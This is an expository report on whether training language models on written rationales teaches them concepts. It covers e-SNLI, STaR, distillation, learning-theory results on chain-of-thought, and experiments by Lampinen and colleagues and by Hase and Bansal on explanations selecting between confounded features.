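# Whether training language models on rationales teaches them concepts

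## What rationale training is and what would count as learning a concept

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text, which lets it write one word at a time. Developers adapt the model to a task by training it further on examples. Along with questions and right answers, these examples often include rationales, which are written explanations of why an answer is right. Training on rationales can raise a model's scores, sometimes by a lot. It is harder to establish whether the model also learns the concepts that the rationales express, because a model that has only learned to write such explanations may produce much the same text on most questions.

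*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) presented a large early collection of rationales, and one of its examples recurs throughout this report. The first sentence describes an adult, dressed in black, who holds a stick, and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). The answer is contradiction, and the rationale reads: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." The concept here is simply that a hand with something in it is not empty.

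### Where the rationale goes

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, a survey of training on written reasoning, distinguish three ways of building a training text out of these pieces:

- The rationale comes before the answer: the two sentences, then the remark about hands, then "contradiction".
- The rationale comes after the answer: the two sentences, then "contradiction", then the remark about hands.
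- The rationale is a separate task. The pair of sentences appears twice, once with a prefix that requests the label and once with a prefix that requests the explanation.

All of these are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a training program adjusts the network so that it gives each word of an example text a higher probability. Write x for the question, r for the rationale and y for the answer. With the rationale first, training reduces the quantity

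−log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r),

so the model learns to get from the question to the rationale, and from both to the answer. With the rationale last, the quantity is −log p(y | x) − log p(r | x, y). As separate tasks, it is −log p(y | x) − λ log p(r | x), where λ sets how much the rationales count.

Whether the rationale comes before or after the answer affects what an experiment can show. Text that a model writes before its answer is called a trace, or chain of thought, and the model can use that text when it picks the answer. A better score may then come from the written steps themselves. A model that answers first, or that learned its rationales as a separate task, doesn't have this help when it answers. If it still beats a model without rationale training, the training must have changed how it handles the question. Chen and colleagues find that putting the rationale first is the most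 common order, since it lets a model break a hard problem into parts, though an early mistake can carry through to the answer.

Human rationales are expensive, so many now come from other models. In distillation, a student model trains on text from a stronger teacher model. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models in business, formally describes how rationales change the training data from pairs (question, teacher's answer) to triples that also include the rationale. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh, Li and colleagues took rationales from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and trained much smaller models to produce them as a separate task. On the e-SNLI data, a student with 220 million parameters needed only an eighth of the examples to outperform the same model trained on all of them without rationales.

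Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example text to copy. The model writes a trace and an answer, and a program checks the answer. If the answer is right, training makes the whole text more probable, including the trace, regardless of what the trace contains.

### From paid annotators to reasoning models

Camburu and colleagues hired 6,325 crowd workers to write explanations for sentence pairs from SNLI, a popular benchmark of 570,000 pairs. They worried that a network could label the pairs using shortcuts, which are surface features that predict the answer in the training data but not in general. Earlier researchers had found that a network could pick the right label 67% of the time without seeing the first sentence. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and a network can learn this without learning when one sentence follows from another.

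Shortcuts produced correct labels far more often than correct explanations. Of the first 100 test pairs, a network given only the second sentence labelled 66 correctly, while a similar network produced only about 7 correct explanations. A network given both sentences, which chose the label before writing the explanation, scored 83.96%, against 84.01% for the same design without explanations. But only 35% of the explanations that accompanied its correct labels were correct. Camburu and colleagues then reversed the order, so that one network wrote an explanation and a second chose the label from the explanation alone. The share of correct explanations rose to 64%, while label accuracy fell by about two points.

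They also tested the label-first network on two other collections of sentence pairs. These tests are out of distribution, meaning that the test cases differ in kind from the training cases, while a test on fresh pairs from SNLI is in distribution. Accuracy rose by less than half a point on each collection. On the more varied one, under 2% of the explanations for right labels were correct, and most were nonsense or off topic. The networks were small by later standards and each hand-graded sample had only 100 pairs, so the exact percentages are rough. Still, in this early large trial, the network could explain some of its labels but was hardly better at choosing them.

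*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for most annotators. Its method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, starts with a handful of worked examples (ten for one of the tests) and a large set of questions with known answers. The model writes a rationale and an answer for each question, and a program keeps only the rationales that led to the right answer. For each question the model got wrong, the program gives it the right answer as a hint and prompts it for a rationale that leads there. The program then deletes the hint, so the training text reads as if the model had reached the answer without help. The original model trains on all the kept rationales and answers, and the improved model begins the next round.

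On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, a 6-billion-parameter model trained with STaR reached 72.5%, against 60.0% for the same model trained on answers alone. On grade-school math problems, the scores were 10.7% and 5.8%. These comparisons don't separate the effect of training on traces from the effect of writing one before each test answer, which only the STaR model did. A result on addition is more suggestive, because the model solved many nine- and ten-digit sums after training only on shorter ones.

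Zelikman and colleagues point out that their loop approximates RL. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the direction in which RL adjusts the model is an average of

1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r̂ | x),

where r̂ and ŷ are the rationale and answer that the model wrote. The first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so those texts drop out, just as they do in the filter. No factor measures whether r̂ is any good. On a question with five options a model will be right a fifth of the time by luck, and a lucky rationale passes the filter with the rest. This did harm in practice. When Zelikman and colleagues made the sampling more random in order to collect more rationales, more right answers came with wrong reasoning, and the models trained on them were worse.

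*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes the core of STaR as sampling rationales and verifying them, and extends the idea to the strategies a model uses to search for a solution. Today's reasoning models, which write an often long trace before they answer, draw heavily on this line of work. The usual training method, according to Chen and colleagues, is SFT on traces followed by RL.

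### Why people expected it to work

One argument for training on rationales is that they contain more useful information than answers alone. Hsieh and colleagues illustrate this with a word problem about how much more carpet Jesse needs to cover an 11-by-15-foot room if she already has 16 square feet. The answer alone, 149, would help little with the next problem. A rationale can include the rule that area is length times width, which a small model might otherwise need many answered problems to learn.

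*BRIDGE* (2025), a more recent distillation method, makes the stronger claim that training on the teacher's rationales "forces" the smaller model to "internalize the teacher's deductive process". The training does not guarantee this, because it only penalises the model for giving the teacher's words a low probability. The model can reduce the penalty by learning the concept or by learning which phrases go with which questions, which may work nearly as well on familiar questions.

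The other argument is an analogy with people. In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues recorded eight students thinking aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics. Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) report in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* that the four who later did best on the test problems averaged 82% and had offered about 15 explanations per example unprompted, while the other four averaged 46% and had offered fewer than three. Able students may simply explain more, so the 1994 study tested the effect of explaining in an experiment. Fourteen eighth-graders explained to themselves each of 101 sentences about the circulation of the blood, while ten others read the same text twice. Scores rose by 32 points among the explainers and 22 among the rereaders. On the harder questions, such as why the pulmonary vein has no valve (which no sentence in the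 text answers), the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. The explainers also studied for about twice as long, two hours against one, which may account for some of their advantage.

Later research on people supports prompting learners to explain, with reservations. Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, pooled the studies in mathematics and found small to moderate gains immediately after the lesson, but much less evidence for gains in classrooms or lasting retention. *Eliciting explanations* (2016) reports that a growing number of studies found prompts to explain helped some kinds of learning and hurt others. The wording of the prompt may also matter. In a breakdown of one meta-analysis by Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), the average benefit was 0.87 standard deviations for prompts to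 conceptualise the material and 0.42 for prompts to justify an answer. The two figures come from different sets of studies, so other differences could explain the gap, but the comparison is relevant to rationale training because most training rationales justify a given answer.

These findings about students may not fully carry over to models. The students made up their own explanations, tying each new sentence to earlier ones or to things they already knew, whereas a model in SFT learns to reproduce explanations it is given. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* points out that early research on self-explanation compared students who explained with students who had no explanation, so it could not separate the act of explaining from the content of the explanation. In the study's own preliminary results, explanations supplied by the instructor helped students less than those they produced themselves,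 which suggests that the act matters. If the analogy with students holds at all, it fits STaR better than training on other people's rationales, though even STaR trains its model to imitate the text once it exists.

### What acquiring a concept could mean

Philosophers disagree about what understanding consists in, and their disagreement bears on which experiments should count.

For a pragmatist, to understand a word is to be disposed to use it correctly, whatever goes on inside. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, turn this into a definition. They represent a subject by a set of questions, a probability that each question comes up, and a score between 0 and 1 for every possible answer. A system understands the subject if its average score is above a passing grade, such as 0.7, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer, one that scores 0. The second condition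 is strict. To have a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, a system can give one only about once in 2,000 questions. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take nearly 6,000 random questions with no ridiculous answers.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose using explanations to shorten the examination, since a system that explains its answer has in effect answered many similar unasked questions. This is reasonable for a pupil who has never seen the explanation before, but much less safe for a model trained on thousands of explanations, because we don't know whether learning to give them also teaches the model to answer the other questions.

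Referentialists think that understanding language requires connecting words to what they stand for, so that someone who understands a sentence can tell what would make it true. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a creature that intercepts messages between two people and learns the patterns well enough to impersonate one of them, though it has never met anything the messages are about. They expect the impersonation to fail eventually. Even in this example, the evidence that the creature lacks understanding is a failure of behaviour.

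Internalists hold that understanding requires the right internal structures, so two systems that give identical answers could differ in whether they understand. They object to behavioural tests because any finite set of questions leaves some things untested, so a crude system may pass. Leyton-Brown and Shoham reply that nobody has defined the right internal structures clearly enough to check for them.

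The most workable definition for training experiments is close to the pragmatist one. A model has acquired a concept if it uses the concept correctly in new cases, including cases where surface cues mislead. Merely stating the concept is not enough. The internalist complaint still has some force, because evidence from inside the network can give reason to expect the model to succeed on untested questions.

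### Four tests

These accounts suggest four tests, which the stick can illustrate.

1. Success where shortcuts fail. Put the sentence about the stick next to "An adult is not empty-handed." In SNLI, negation is a strong sign of contradiction, but this statement follows from the first sentence. A model that goes by the word "not" will get it wrong. One success of this kind proves little, since the model may have found some other shortcut, and the test gains weight as researchers rule more of them out.

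2. Transfer to new uses. Who can open a door without putting anything down, a waiter with a plate in each hand or a hiker with a rucksack? There is no pair of sentences here and no label, but full hands still decide the matter. Success is strong evidence. Failure is harder to read, because the model may have the concept and lack something else that the new task requires.

3. Internal steps that match the concept. Between question and answer a network computes a great many intermediate values. If it uses the concept, some of these should track whether the hands are full, and researchers who alter those values should see the answer change. It is not enough to find the information somewhere in the network, since a network can carry information that plays no part in its answer.

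4. Explanations that change when behaviour changes. Suppose that further training leads the model to ignore the first sentence and label pairs by single words. If its rationales reflect whatever produces its labels, they should stop mentioning the stick. If they go on about hands as before, the model has learned to explain and to label as two separate skills.

A pragmatist could be satisfied with the tests for shortcuts and transfer, while an internalist would also require a test of the network's internal steps. The fourth test is whether the concept in the rationale is the one the model uses to produce its answer, which neither account settles.

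### Plausible, valid, useful, faithful

Much confusion in this field comes from calling a rationale "good" without saying in what respect. A rationale is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and valid if every step is correct for the problem. It is useful if writing it raises the chance of a right answer, and faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. Chen and colleagues use "unfaithful" for a different fault, where a trace's conclusion differs from the answer that follows. Some invented replies to the carpet problem, whose answer is 149, show each property without the other three.

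| Property | What the model writes | Why the other three are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | "The floor is 11 × 15 = 155 square feet. She has 16, so she needs 139." | The product is 165, and the slip leads to a wrong answer. The model in fact copied 139 from an earlier example in its prompt. |
| Valid | Forty lines of logical symbols that correctly derive 149, written after the answer | Hardly any reader can follow them, and they come too late to help. The model in fact recalled 149 from its training data. |
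| Useful | "11 carpets times 15 carpets, minus the floor, is small." | Suppose the model is right more often after writing this than after writing nothing. The text is still wrong, convinces nobody and does not name the calculation behind the answer. |
| Faithful | "I added all three numbers because the question says 'more'." | This is how the model got 42. The method is wrong, no reader would accept it, and it does not lead to 149. |

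Real training data can include rationales that don't support their own answers. In one CommonsenseQA question, Billy is waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the answer key oddly places him at a train station. Zelikman and colleagues print a rationale from a model that had learned to expect hints, which says that people wait for flights at the airport and therefore the answer is train station. The reasoning supports the airport, and the model seems to have taken its answer from the hint, which the rationale never mentions. A filter that checks only final answers would keep this rationale. Other rationales only restated the question. Zelikman and colleagues called these "perhaps useful to the model", although they explained nothing to a reader.

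Different checks test different properties. Crowd workers ranked STaR's rationales above human-written ones, but this is only weak evidence of plausibility because the human set included the line "Rivers flow trough valleys" more than 400 times. Camburu and colleagues graded explanations for correctness, which is close to validity. Faithfulness is the hardest to check because a reader cannot see it in the text. The explain-first version of e-SNLI ensures part of it by design, because the second network chooses a label from the explanation alone. However, it remains unknown why the first network wrote that explanation.

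## What learning theory says rationales can add

Learning theory studies how many examples a learner needs to pick the right function from a set of candidates. A learner is any procedure that takes examples and returns a function, such as training a neural network. The theory gives a precise form to the argument Hsieh and colleagues made with the carpet problem, that a rationale contains more useful information than an answer alone.

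### A hidden parity

Suppose the input is a string of 20 bits, and the answer is 1 if a hidden subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Mathematicians call this the parity of the subset. Each position is either in the subset or not, so there are 2^20 (1,048,576) possible subsets.

A final answer gives at most one bit of information, so the learner needs at least 20 examples to identify the right subset. With random inputs, it needs about 22 on average. Any two different subsets give different answers on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets.

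A trace can be added to each example. It goes through the input from left to right and, after each bit, gives the parity so far of the positions that count. If the input is all ones, this running parity changes exactly at the positions in the subset. With six bits and a hidden subset of positions 2, 3 and 5, the trace is 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. One such example reveals the whole subset, whether there are six bits or 20. A random input reveals less, because a 0 leaves the running parity unchanged whether or not its position counts. Each random example therefore settles about half of the positions that are still unknown, and with 20 bits about six examples are enough on average.

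These figures measure information, not the amount of training needed. A computer can easily find the subset from 22 answers by solving linear equations, but a neural network doesn't learn that way. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that, for a subset of k out of d bits, ordinary networks of limited size need at least on the order of d^(k−1) training steps. With 20 bits, adding one more bit to the subset would multiply the training steps by about 20. Running parities avoid this problem because each value depends only on the previous value and one new bit.

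Two papers also prove results about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Kim and Suzuki showed in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) that transformers can learn subset parities when the training data include intermediate parities. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better guarantee for learning the parity of all the input bits with intermediate steps than without them.

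### Measuring what a trace adds

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, define a general measure of how much traces help. Let h* be the true function, which gives both a trace and an answer for every input x, and let H be the set of candidates. Choose an error rate ε that would be acceptable. A candidate h is bad if its answers differ from those of h* on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The CoT information is

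I(ε) = the smallest value, over all bad h, of −log P[h and h* give the same trace and the same answer on x],

where P is the probability over random inputs. This probability is the chance that a bad candidate survives one example. If the bad candidate that is hardest to catch matches h* on 99% of inputs, I(ε) is about 0.01. If it matches on only 10%, I(ε) is about 2.3.

The main result for a finite set of candidates takes only a few lines to prove. A bad candidate survives m independent examples with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)). The chance that any bad candidate survives is then at most |H|·e^(−m·I(ε)), where |H| is the number of candidates. To bring this below a small failure probability δ, it is enough to have

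m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

examples. With answers alone, the standard formula has ε in place of I(ε). If d stands for the complexity of the candidate set (here log |H|), traces reduce the requirement from about d/ε to about d/I(ε). I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so traces cannot hurt as long as some candidate fits all of them. If the traces are unrelated to the answers, they bring no gain. If every trace spells out the whole function, I(ε) is infinite and one example is enough.

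How much traces help depends heavily on the task. Altabaa and colleagues computed the measure for finite automata, simple machines that move from state to state as they read symbols and then accept or reject the input. The trace was the sequence of states. For ten-symbol inputs, the theory predicted that one example with a trace would be worth about 600 without, and in simulations traces reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of between 100 and 1,000. For another class of functions, which repeatedly applied a threshold to the last eight bits, the predicted reduction was only sixfold and the measured one about fivefold.

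In the parity example, the measure misses most of the benefit of traces. A candidate with one wrong position matches the true trace and answer whenever that bit is 0, which is half the time, so I(ε) is log 2. Without traces, the same calculation also gives log 2, because every wrong subset matches the true answer half the time. Either way, the guarantee requires 20 examples plus a few more for confidence, although six with traces are enough on average. The measure depends only on the bad candidate that is hardest to rule out, but most wrong subsets differ from the right one in many positions, so a few examples with traces rule them out.

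The measure extends to a shifted test distribution. A candidate now counts as bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, while P is the chance that it matches h* on a training input. The resulting quantity takes the place of I(ε) in the formula. For the parity example with random test inputs, it behaves as follows:

| Training examples | Information | Average number needed |
|---|---|---|
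| Answers only, random inputs | log 2 | about 22 |
| Traces, random inputs | log 2 | about 6 |
| Answers only, input always all ones | 0 | no number is enough |
| Traces, input always all ones | infinite | 1 |
| Traces, random inputs with the last bit always 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

In the last case, every trace is correct and the learner can reproduce them all, but the data don't show whether the last position counts. The learner can therefore be perfect on the training distribution and still fail on half of the test inputs. Traces help with unfamiliar cases only if the training inputs use the parts of the function that those cases need. For automata, Altabaa and colleagues prove a learning guarantee that holds for test inputs of any length, provided the training inputs are long enough to reach every state. The traces then eventually show every move the machine can make.

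### Visible and hidden steps

A language model uses the same network to write every word of its trace. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) model this as a single unknown rule applied T times, each time adding one symbol based on the text so far. The last symbol is the answer. The learner sees either the answer alone or all T symbols.

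They measure the complexity of the set of possible rules by its VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination of 0s and 1s. With answers alone, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to T·d, and for some sets of rules no learner can do better. With traces, a number proportional to d·log T is enough. For a finite set of rules, their guarantee is the same in both cases, as in the parity example.

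Traces can make a bigger difference to computing time. A learner given traces only has to find a rule that predicts each next symbol, while a learner given only answers must also work out the hidden steps. This can be computationally infeasible even when predicting the next symbol is easy.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) remove the factor log T in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, so with traces the number of examples need not depend on the length of the trace. They also show that with answers alone, the number can grow at almost any rate between constant and proportional to T, depending on the set of rules, so hiding the steps does not always greatly increase the number of examples needed. Li (2026) proves in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* that learning to reproduce a whole trace takes at most a constant factor more examples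 than learning to predict a single step.

Li's learner is far too slow to use, because answering each new question requires considering all the traces that the candidates could produce. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) matches its rate for binary symbols with a much simpler method, a majority vote among rules that each fit a random resample of the data.

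The number of examples needed does not depend on length because every step uses the same rule. If each step had its own rule, the learner would have to learn T rules, and the number of examples needed would grow in proportion to T even with traces.

### Longer problems made of familiar steps

Traces can also turn an unfamiliar problem into familiar ones. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, give the example of 7 × 26. A model that has learned only single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition can write 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. But an early mistake can change all the later problems. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting error can stay bounded, grow linearly or grow exponentially with the number of steps, depending on how strongly the steps amplify small differences.

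Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, bound the error for a model that has seen examples of the separate steps but never a full solution, or even a question with its answer, from the target task. Suppose the task has T steps of k tokens each (tokens are the words or word pieces that a model writes). Let R_i be the model's average loss on step i when all the earlier steps are correct, and let B be the largest possible loss. Then

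loss on the final answer ≤ (B·k / log 2) · (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_T).

The proof is based on the first wrong step. If the model's most probable token is wrong, the right token has a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that token is at least log 2. Averaged over the k tokens of the step, the loss is at least (log 2)/k. A model with a low average loss must therefore make few wrong steps, and adding up the chances of a wrong step across all steps gives the bound.

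With n training examples for each step, the bound becomes, apart from constants and logarithms,

k · (total step loss of the best available predictor + √(T/n)).

Going from 4 steps to 16 doubles the second term, √(T/n), and four times as many examples per step would return it to its original size. If each step were a separate learning problem, the term would be T/√n. The smaller term requires that every step use the same predictor, so that all nT examples train it. The first term can still grow in proportion to T. Liang and colleagues also construct a parity-like task for which the √(T/n) term cannot be improved, at least for a learner that simply minimises its training loss on the steps.

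The bound covers out-of-distribution cases only in the limited sense that they combine familiar steps in new ways. If the steps also differ from those in training, the bound gains another term for each step, equal to the largest difference any available predictor could have between its loss on the old kind of step and its loss on the new kind. For a flexible network, this difference could be large enough to make the bound useless.

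The experiments are consistent with the theory. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to apply operations such as reversal and rotation to short strings of symbols. After training on three-step tasks with traces, it solved 99.3% of new three-step tasks and 79.3% of nine-step tasks. When trained without traces, it solved 75.9% and 5.1%.

A model that trained on single steps and wrote traces at test time solved 91.8% of three-step tasks but only 22.3% of nine-step tasks. If its error rate per step had stayed the same, it would have solved about 77% of the nine-step tasks. The steps in longer tasks were probably less like those in training, because each step lists the operations still to come and single-step training contains no long lists. Like STaR's scores on CommonsenseQA, these results combine the effect of training on traces with the effect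 of writing them at test time.

### From identifying a function to computing it

The results on CoT information and visible steps mostly assume that the traces are correct and that some candidate fits them. In the parity example, one wrong value in the middle of an all-ones trace makes the learner misjudge two positions, though whether real networks are this fragile is a question for experiments with incorrect traces. Traces that no candidate fits can also do harm. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case where some candidate gets every answer right but no candidate can produce any of the traces. A learner that tries to match the traces then has no basis for choosing between candidates, while one that learned from the answers alone would succeed.

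Even correct traces can be hard to learn from if they come from different sources. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) considers two sources that always reach the same right answer by different steps. Either source alone would be easy to learn from. But if each covers a different part of the inputs, learning from both can be computationally infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, even when the learner knows which source wrote each trace. This may help explain why developers put so much work into filtering traces and rewriting them in a uniform style.

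For concepts, the most important assumption is which candidates the learner can choose from. In the pair of sentences about the stick, a rule about full hands gives the label "contradiction", but so does a rule that reacts to the word "empty-handed". The rationale counts against the second rule only if a model that uses this rule could not also write the rationale. If the candidates include every combination of a way to label and a way to explain, the traces are unrelated to the answers in the sense of the theory, and they add nothing. The theorems take the set of candidates as given, so they cannot show whether real networks allow every such combination.

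A network can also learn the right function without computing it the way the trace describes. Once it has identified the hidden subset, it could count all the ones in the subset at once and check whether the total is odd, instead of keeping a running parity. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out that, with enough numerical precision, a shallow circuit can compute parity by counting, so the task does not inherently require a series of steps.

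*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies a training method that starts with written parity steps and then removes them in stages. The network still needs fewer examples than it would without the steps, and it ends up doing the whole computation internally. The traces have helped it learn the function even though it no longer writes them. If a network that computes parity by counting were also trained to write running parities, its traces could be valid on every input without being faithful. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out which method it uses, as they did when they found two-stage circuits in some trained models.

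## Experiments in which explanations decide between two possible concepts

Learning theory leaves open whether real networks learn to answer and to explain separately, but an experiment can test this. Researchers can train a model on examples where two rules always give the same answer, with explanations that mention only one of the rules. Testing the model on cases where the rules disagree then shows whether learning the explanations changed its answers.

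Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind ran this experiment in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. They used reinforcement learning to train agents, which are networks that choose actions in a simulated world, from images of their surroundings and from rewards. Unlike today's language models, the agents were small and began with no knowledge of language.

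### Finding the odd one out

The agent is in a room with four objects and earns a reward for choosing the odd one out. In the two-dimensional version, the objects vary in colour, shape, texture and position. One object is unique in one respect, such as being the only green one. The other features come in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons, so the agent has to compare all four objects.

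During training, the agent also learned to predict short sentences that a program generated from templates. When the agent was next to an object, the sentence described the object, such as "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After the agent made a choice, the sentence gave a reason, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". Lampinen and colleagues count both as explanations. The network had one output for actions and another for sentences, with shared layers beneath them. The agent never read the sentences and did not need them at test time. This setup resembles training on rationales as a separate task.

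In two dimensions, agents that learned the sentences chose correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for agents without them. In a three-dimensional version, the figures were 92.7% and 29.5%, where guessing would give 25%. The agents without sentences learned mainly the easy features. In two dimensions, they mastered the episodes where position mattered and partly learned colour, but hardly learned shape or texture. The sentences made no difference when only position and colour ever mattered.

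In a harder task, the agent had to experiment to find which dimension determined the reward in each episode. If the dimension was texture, for example, only an object with a unique texture earned a reward. For the first three trials, the agent had a wand that could change one feature of one object, so it could make an object unique in some way, choose it and see whether it earned a reward. On the fourth trial, it had no wand and had to choose among objects that were unique in different ways. Agents that had learned to predict sentences naming the hidden dimension made this last choice correctly in 90.5% of the hard episodes, compared with 24.6% for agents that had not.

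### Pulling the features apart

In those tasks the rewards identify the right rule, in principle. Lampinen and colleagues removed that information in a confounded version, where the target in every training episode was unique in colour, shape and texture, and the other three objects matched each other in all three. At test time one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and another a unique texture, while the fourth was not unique in any way. Some agents learned no sentences. The others learned sentences that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. The percentages below are averages over three training runs.

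| Feature | Agents without sentences chose the object unique in it | Agents with sentences about it chose that object |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

The first column adds up to 95%, so even the agents that got no sentences had learned to choose something unique. The sentences determined which kind of uniqueness the agents looked for.

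The effect is strikingly large given that neither the rewards nor the sentences required it. An agent could have described texture but chosen by colour, and still collected every reward and predicted every sentence. Instead, these networks mostly chose by the feature they described, which is direct evidence that training on explanations can select a concept.

### Reasons or descriptions

Lampinen and colleagues tested several simpler possible causes of the gains. Sentences drawn at random from all possible rooms gave no benefit, so an extra prediction task is not enough by itself. Predicting the image, which supplies far more information at every step, was neither necessary nor sufficient. The agent also gained nothing from practising on episodes in which an instruction such as "red" told it which object to fetch. Sentences that fitted the room but did not depend on what the agent was doing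 helped more slowly in the ordinary task and not at all in the wand task.

These controls come from the ordinary and wand tasks, so they don't show whether the reasons mattered in the confounded task. In that task, the descriptions and the reasons both mentioned only the chosen dimension. An agent that has to call each object it approaches a triangle or a square must represent shape somewhere in its shared layers. It may then choose by shape because shape is the easiest feature to use, even if no sentence gives shape as a reason.

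Tests of descriptions and explanations separately gave mixed results. Descriptions alone were enough for the agents to learn the ordinary two-dimensional task, but in the hard wand task the agents learned only from sentences that said why a choice was right or wrong. The safest conclusion about the confounded task is therefore that predicting text about a feature makes a network more likely to rely on that feature, and phrasing that text as an explanation may have added nothing.

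The explanations were also always true, though incomplete, and they named the same dimension throughout an agent's training. Human rationales are less consistent. The concepts were simple too. Shape is visible in the image, but no single word shows whether one sentence contradicts another.

### Learners that only watch

The agents in the 2022 study learned partly by trial and error, which language models do not do in SFT. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, repeated the confounded experiment with agents trained only by imitating an expert program's recorded actions. These agents also generalised according to the feature mentioned in their explanations. This makes the finding more relevant to language models, but it is not independent confirmation, because several of the same researchers used the same simulated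 rooms and a similar network.

The 2023 study also tested the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla on a text version of the wand task. The prompt contained four worked episodes in which the hidden dimension was always one of two, such as colour or shape, and the test episode used the remaining dimension. Chinchilla could handle the new dimension only if the prompt included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Either one improved its results substantially, and the results were most reliable with both.

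This shows that explanations can help a model generalise from a few examples, but it is a different kind of evidence from a training experiment, because the explanations were only in Chinchilla's prompt. Chinchilla also wrote its own explanations before the final choice, and that text may have contributed to the result.

### A counting task where explanations failed

A year before *Tell me why!*, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, had tried something similar with less success. Their model, RoBERTa, was a language model of the kind that labels text instead of writing it. It received sequences of 20 numbers such as

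962, 1, 80, 80, 34, 40, 99, …

and had to label each 0 or 1. The first number, the index, stands for two pairs of numbers. For index 962 the pairs are (80, 40) and (17, 27). The next number says which pair to use. Here it is 1, so the label is 1 if the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. A full explanation lists the index and both pairs: (962, 80, 40, 17, 27).

The training set had 5,000 sequences with 500 different indices. Without explanations, RoBERTa reached about 62% accuracy. Hase and Bansal added a search program that found explanations from other training sequences and attached them to the input, and accuracy rose above 98%. When RoBERTa was trained on ten times as many sequences without explanations, it reached only 87%. Explanations supplied as input can be very useful when they contain facts that are hard to work out from the examples.

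Explanations were much less useful for choosing between two features. Hase and Bansal trained models on data in which the two pairs pointed to the same label either always or only half the time, and tested them all on data in which the pairs agreed half the time. They also compared full explanations with shorter ones that listed only the pair that mattered.

| Explanation in the input | Pairs agree half the time in training | Pairs always agree in training |
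|---|---|---|
| Both pairs | above 99% | about 75% |
| Only the pair that matters | about 75% | about 75% |

A model that answered 1 whenever either pair favoured 1 would score 75%, because it would be right on the half of the test cases where the pairs agree and on half of the rest. Hase and Bansal think their models probably did this.

Neither kind of explanation worked in the right-hand column, which is the closest match to the confounded rooms. When the pairs always agree, a model can fit the training labels equally well while ignoring the number that indicates which pair to use. The failure at the bottom left is stranger, because there the training labels do count against the crude rule. A person given only the numbers 80 and 40 might take them as an instruction to count 80s and 40s, but Hase and Bansal point out that the model just receives two more numbers at the end of a list. They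 conclude that explanations can help a model choose between features that fit the training data equally well only if the model can already interpret the explanations.

### Predicting an explanation and reading one

The obvious difference between the studies is that Lampinen's agents predicted explanations, while RoBERTa received them as input. Lampinen and colleagues have some evidence that this matters. When their agents received the explanations as input, they did no better than agents trained without explanations. Agents that both received and predicted the explanations benefited less than agents that only predicted them, presumably because they could copy the text without learning anything about the task.

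Hase and Bansal chose to use explanations as input because they had reviewed earlier studies that trained language models to write explanations, including the e-SNLI study, and found no improvement in task scores. They called it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to explain coherently without this affecting how it did the task.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because test scores cannot distinguish between rules that give the same answers on the test. If the agents in the confounded rooms had been tested only in more rooms of the same kind, those that chose by colour and those that chose by shape would have earned the same score. Many earlier studies could have missed an effect for this reason. This does not fully explain the e-SNLI results, since those networks hardly improved out of distribution either.

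The studies also differ in what the learner had to do with the explanations. Each agent had to settle on one of three visible features, with the same hint repeated over thousands of episodes. RoBERTa had to connect each explanation to a new pair of numbers and then count them. A fair comparison would train a model to predict the explanations in the counting task, which Hase and Bansal did not do. Until someone separates these factors, the claim that explanations work as targets but not as inputs goes beyond the evidence.

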